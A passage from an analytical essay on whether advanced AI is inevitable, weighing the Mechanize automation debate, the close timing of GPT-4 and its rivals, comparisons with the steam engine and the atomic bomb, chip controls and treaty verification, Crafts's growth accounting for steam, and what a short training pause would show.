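Drago thinks developers have to start soon, because workers who have lost their wages cannot pay for tools. He wrote in 2025 that agents still worked poorly and that tools were more useful, though such judgements can go out of date quickly in this field. He admits that he cannot guarantee his plan would work. The plan reasonably challenges the claim that AI must take a particular form, but a thriving market for tools would not stop someone else from building agents. Preventing that would require either tools so good that few people wanted to pay for agents, or government bans on agents.

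Both sides have commercial interests in the debate. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing personal AI models of the kind he recommends. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history yet wrote a pamphlet to start one. If full automation were inevitable, he says, nobody would need to recruit for it. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that the outcome is fixed, and they acknowledge that people can hasten or delay it. Someone who holds that view can have good reasons to recruit, including profit.

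The shortage of talented people is a better argument against them. According to press reports in 2025, Meta offered one researcher more than a billion dollars, though Meta disputed the figure. If so few people can advance the field, each is harder to replace than P1 implies. Ord found a similar limit on the Manhattan Project, which could get more money and labour but not many more elite scientists. Still, a researcher who turns down one AI company often joins another. Their refusal slows the field only if they leave it or many others also refuse.

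The critics also doubt that full automation would be good for most people. Barnett and colleagues expect it to bring new cures and great wealth. But Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett estimated a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people would live on investments, charity and government payments, since governments already redistribute a lot of money. Drago replies that many oil-rich states do little for their citizens because those states do not need their citizens' work.

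Keller shares this worry because he believes that technology shapes society. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well. He does not want the United States to stop unilaterally, and he thinks delay causes deaths, for example by keeping self-driving cars off the road. But he objects to people who speed AI up and then describe themselves as carried along by it. *Human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable, but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency.

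This dispute is about whether automation is desirable, but its outcome could affect whether automation happens. If voters came to share Barnett's forecast about wages, some of them would demand laws against full automation, and a defender of P3 would then have to explain why such laws would be too harmful for their governments to pass.

### How soon GPT-4 came

Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, as a modern invention that arrived almost as soon as it could. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022, a much shorter gap than the half-century between Newcomen's engine and Watt's condenser.

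The estimate treats computing power as the last missing prerequisite. A model like GPT-4 also needed the transformer, a vast collection of text, and a company willing to spend more than $100 million on it. Computing power depended on people's choices too, because Nvidia's revenue reflects how many chips they decided to buy. If OpenAI's backers had been more cautious, the same chips could have gone to video games and scientific research for several more years.

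A short wait for the first success also doesn't show that anyone else was close. Better evidence that others were close is that Google and Anthropic both released models of about the same ability within a year of GPT-4. Meta put a comparable model online for anyone to download in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Later gaps have sometimes been shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests.

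These gaps support the claim that losing one company would change little now. They are weaker evidence for the wider claim, because the companies were not independent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, all these models used the transformer, and the followers knew from OpenAI's success that the approach worked. As with the American and Soviet bombs, nobody can tell from the dates alone how long Google or DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had never existed.

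Falling costs make it even harder to keep an existing capability in a few hands. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about four and a half years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many people will therefore probably be able to build any model that one company can build today, eventually. This trend is weaker evidence about models that nobody has built yet, because leading companies have been spending more on each new model.

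### AI beside the two inventions

The table compares the features that affected how the steam engine and the bomb came about. The AI column describes today's systems and the effort to build more advanced ones.

| Feature | Steam engine | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable builders | Perhaps one team in 1712 | One government during the war, several afterwards | Perhaps ten to twenty companies, mostly American or Chinese |
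| Cost | A workshop and a mine owner willing to pay | $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of a year's national output | More than $100 million for GPT-4; far more for the data centres companies now plan |
| Visibility of the goal | Clear: drain a mine for less than horses cost | Clear: a nuclear explosion | Vague: experts disagree about what would count |
| Secrecy | Little | Strict, but spies got through | Mixed: some companies publish their models, others guard them |
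| Substitutes | Horses and waterwheels | For some countries, a nuclear-armed ally | Human workers and simpler software |
| Speed of spread | About a hundred engines in 21 years | Nine countries in eighty years | Hundreds of millions of users within three years of ChatGPT's release |
| Ease of verification | Easy, though nobody needed it | Inspectors can count nuclear material but have missed secret programmes | Large data centres are easy to find, but what they compute is not |

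*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) objected to the growing number of calls for a similar crash programme in AI. It argued that five features of the Manhattan Project did not properly apply to AI. Physicists had done most of the hard science before 1942, the project had one well-defined problem, and it gathered an unusual number of the world's experts. It also had money on a scale that only a state at war was likely to provide, and its scientists were afraid of Hitler.

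The point about money no longer holds. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, or about 0.4% of American GDP, the same share that the bomb took in 1944. This was planned rather than actual spending, but the plan came from private companies in peacetime.

Martin and Halina were right that nobody understands the principles behind intelligence as well as physicists understood fission. That makes AI more like the steam engine. Newcomen and Watt built their engines before anyone had a correct theory of heat, and improved them by trial and error. AI developers have made progress in much the same way, finding that larger models trained on more data usually perform better. People can therefore invent something without a theory that explains it, but they are then less able to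 predict what it will do. Physicists estimated the power of the bomb on paper years before the first test, but nobody can do the same for the abilities of a model ten times larger than today's.

Because AI development has no clear goal, companies and governments may disagree for years about whether a system counts as advanced AI, whereas everyone who saw the 1945 test in New Mexico knew that the bomb worked. A treaty against building advanced AI would need a definition that both sides accept. There may also be no single moment when someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

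AI is also funded differently from the bomb. A government had to pay for the whole bomb project before it produced anything useful. AI companies can sell each model and pay for the next with the revenue and with money from investors who expect future returns. Mine owners similarly supported the steam engine while it was still very inefficient. The need for full funding in advance did more than anything else to make the bomb's date uncertain, and its absence is probably the best reason to think AI is harder to stop than the bomb was. Funding AI in stages also gives customers, investors and regulators many chances to influence what companies build, which nobody outside the American government had with the bomb.

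Martin and Halina see one real likeness between AI and the Manhattan Project, which succeeded as engineering but failed to manage what it made. Szilard and several colleagues warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would set off an arms race, but the government used it anyway. AI researchers may likewise have little say over how others use their work. For most purposes, though, Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private firms built piece by piece, while people argued about its form and ownership, until governments regulated it.

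### Secrets, chips and copies

Ord expects key ideas in AI to leak to rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security like that of Los Alamos. He bases this on Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project. A company that planned to make powerful AI safe only after building it would then have almost no time to do so. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied so well, and that sympathy for communism gave it unusually willing helpers. But AI companies are less isolated than Los Alamos was, and their employees often move to competitors.

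If ideas are hard to protect, governments can try to control materials. By the end of the Second World War, Ord reports, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This control could not last, because low-grade ore is too common. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Most are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of such chips to China. Chip factories are much harder to copy than mines, so control of chips could last longer than control of ore did. The restrictions also give the Chinese government a strong reason to develop its own chips.

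Barnett and colleagues think such controls fail when a technology is valuable enough. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given it access to encrypted messages. These efforts failed within five years as encryption software spread online.

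In all three cases, governments tried to control something that already existed, so the cases are evidence about how inventions spread, not about whether inventing them is inevitable. Some controls have also worked for a long time. China kept the secret of silk production from the Mediterranean world for centuries, though information travelled far more slowly then.

The encryption example fits trained models well. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. Training a leading model is more like making plutonium. It takes tens of thousands of chips in one or a few places, and a data centre with 100,000 of them uses well over 100 megawatts. Satellites can find a building of that size. A government would have a much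 better chance of stopping a dangerous model before it was trained than after the file had leaked.

Inspectors still could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in four years, too few to stand out. The critical mass of uranium, by contrast, stays the same. An agreement on AI would need limits that tighten every year, or inspectors who can examine the chips themselves. In the earlier payoff table, poor detection made cheating tempting.

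### How long steam took to show in the economy

If AI changes the economy slowly, a country that waits a year loses little, so P3 gives it less reason to race. Steam, the best-studied precedent, spread slowly. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower of steam in 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent. Steam had only just matched water as a source of power, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farming had barely adopted it.

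Crafts measured the effect on the economy with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its causes. For each kind of engine, he added two parts:

s × k + c × a

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of the engines, and k is the yearly growth of engine capital per worker. In the second part, which covers improvements to the technology itself, c is the size of the engine sector relative to the economy, and a is the rate at which the sector becomes more efficient. Even a remarkable machine adds little to total growth while the economy has few of them. If engines earn 1% of national income and their number per worker grows by 5% a year, the first part adds only 0.05 percentage points to growth.

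For the second part, Crafts calculated how much cheaper power became. In 1900 prices, a horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Britain had about 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, so the saving came to nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

He added railways in a similar way and found that steam contributed very little before 1830. Its effect peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, after engineers had learned to build safe high-pressure boilers. The working paper puts this peak about 80 years after Watt's engine, while the published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts it about a hundred years after. Electricity gave American growth its biggest boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Computers and telecommunications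 had an effect sooner, adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

This method does not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have put their money and effort into something else. It also leaves out indirect benefits, such as those from firms moving closer together. Crafts thinks including them would probably strengthen the finding that steam mattered most after 1850.

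Crafts (2021) applied this history to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*. Steam, electricity and computing all had big effects, but only after a lag. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* gives his reasons for the lag: the technology improves and the equipment gets cheaper only gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for instance, gained most when they also redesigned the building.

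### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument. They compare AI to electricity and call it a "normal" technology, but say that doing so "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They argue against the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages. Invention produces a new method or capability, such as a language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes computer code. Diffusion happens as people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. A model's test score measures only invention, so models can improve quickly while hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. According to Aalborg University's summary, the paper argues that AI's effects will unfold over decades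 and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, P4 is false over any short period. A government that delays a new system by two years, or a company that declines to build it, would lose a little growth and could catch up later. They also reject technological determinism. But their argument is compatible with the claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually, and it may even make restraint less likely, since people seldom try hard to stop a technology they regard as normal.

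Early figures suggest that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted steam or electricity. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, which produces text or images. It spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. AI spreads quickly partly because people already own the phones and computers they need to use it, whereas a mill owner who wanted steam power had to install an engine.

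But Crafts measured productivity, and people can use a technology widely long before it adds much to output. In Bick and colleagues' survey, AI assisted with at most a few per cent of working hours. If the figure was 3% and AI cut the time those tasks took by a quarter, it would produce a one-time saving of 0.75% of all working hours. A country would need gains about nine times as large, every year for ten years, to pull ahead at the 7% a year described earlier as decisive. The 2024 figures are compatible with a lag like those Crafts found, but they come from the first two years and cannot show how long the lag will be.

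The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. If we count from the 1950s, when researchers first used the term "artificial intelligence", AI has already taken about as long as steam. If we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a lag as long as electricity's would last until about 2062. The lags became shorter from steam to electricity to computing, but three cases are too few to predict the next.

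Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that such technologies usually transform societies gradually, but thinks AI could be an exception. If it replaced human labour in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the invention of farming. A standard formula in economics suggests why. Output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is usually about one-third. If the number of workers stays the same and capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by only about 3% a year, because each new machine has fewer people to work with. If machines could do all the work, labour would no longer hold output back, and output could grow by 10% a year along with the machines. Steam engines never had this effect, because each one needed people to run it and to use its power.

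The disagreement between Mechanize and Narayanan and Kapoor therefore depends largely on whether some necessary work will remain that only people can do, or that laws and customers require people to do. The history of steam cannot settle this, since steam engines never came close to replacing workers in general. Crafts describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as "the invention of a new method of invention", and AI that could do research would be another such method. It might find ways to shorten its own lag, which a steam engine could not do.

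*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the reply's author admits to the same wish. This wish may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument, and investors in AI companies have just as much reason to hope the opposite.

### What a pause of a few weeks would show

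In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies agreed. Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 is compatible with his belief that nobody can stop AI altogether, because a slower pace would delay AI without preventing it.

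If one of six equally capable companies stops training for six weeks after a safety scare, the expected first success in the model of competing teams comes only about one week later, because the other five carry on. If all six stop, the delay is the full six weeks. Even that may be an overestimate, because researchers can keep thinking during a pause. If methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, training the same AI model will take about 11% less computing power when work resumes.

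A six-week pause would not affect whether someone eventually builds advanced AI, and would have little effect on when. It could affect the form AI takes if the company uses the time to add safeguards it would otherwise have left out. Shelving a finished model could reduce how widely people use AI, but only until a competitor releases a comparable one.

The claim that no choice could prevent AI is harder to assess. A voluntary six-week pause would show that a company can stop when it wants to, which would disprove the most fatalistic claims about AI, but it wouldn't show that the company could stay stopped. Six weeks is too short for a competitor to gain a decisive lead, so the company would not have had to choose between restraint and survival, a choice it cannot make according to P3. The company would also have decided for itself when to start again.

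A harder test of P3 would be a company that kept its training runs switched off while a rival overtook it, or two governments that let each other inspect their data centres and kept to a limit for several years. If P3 is true, neither the company's pause nor the governments' agreement would last.
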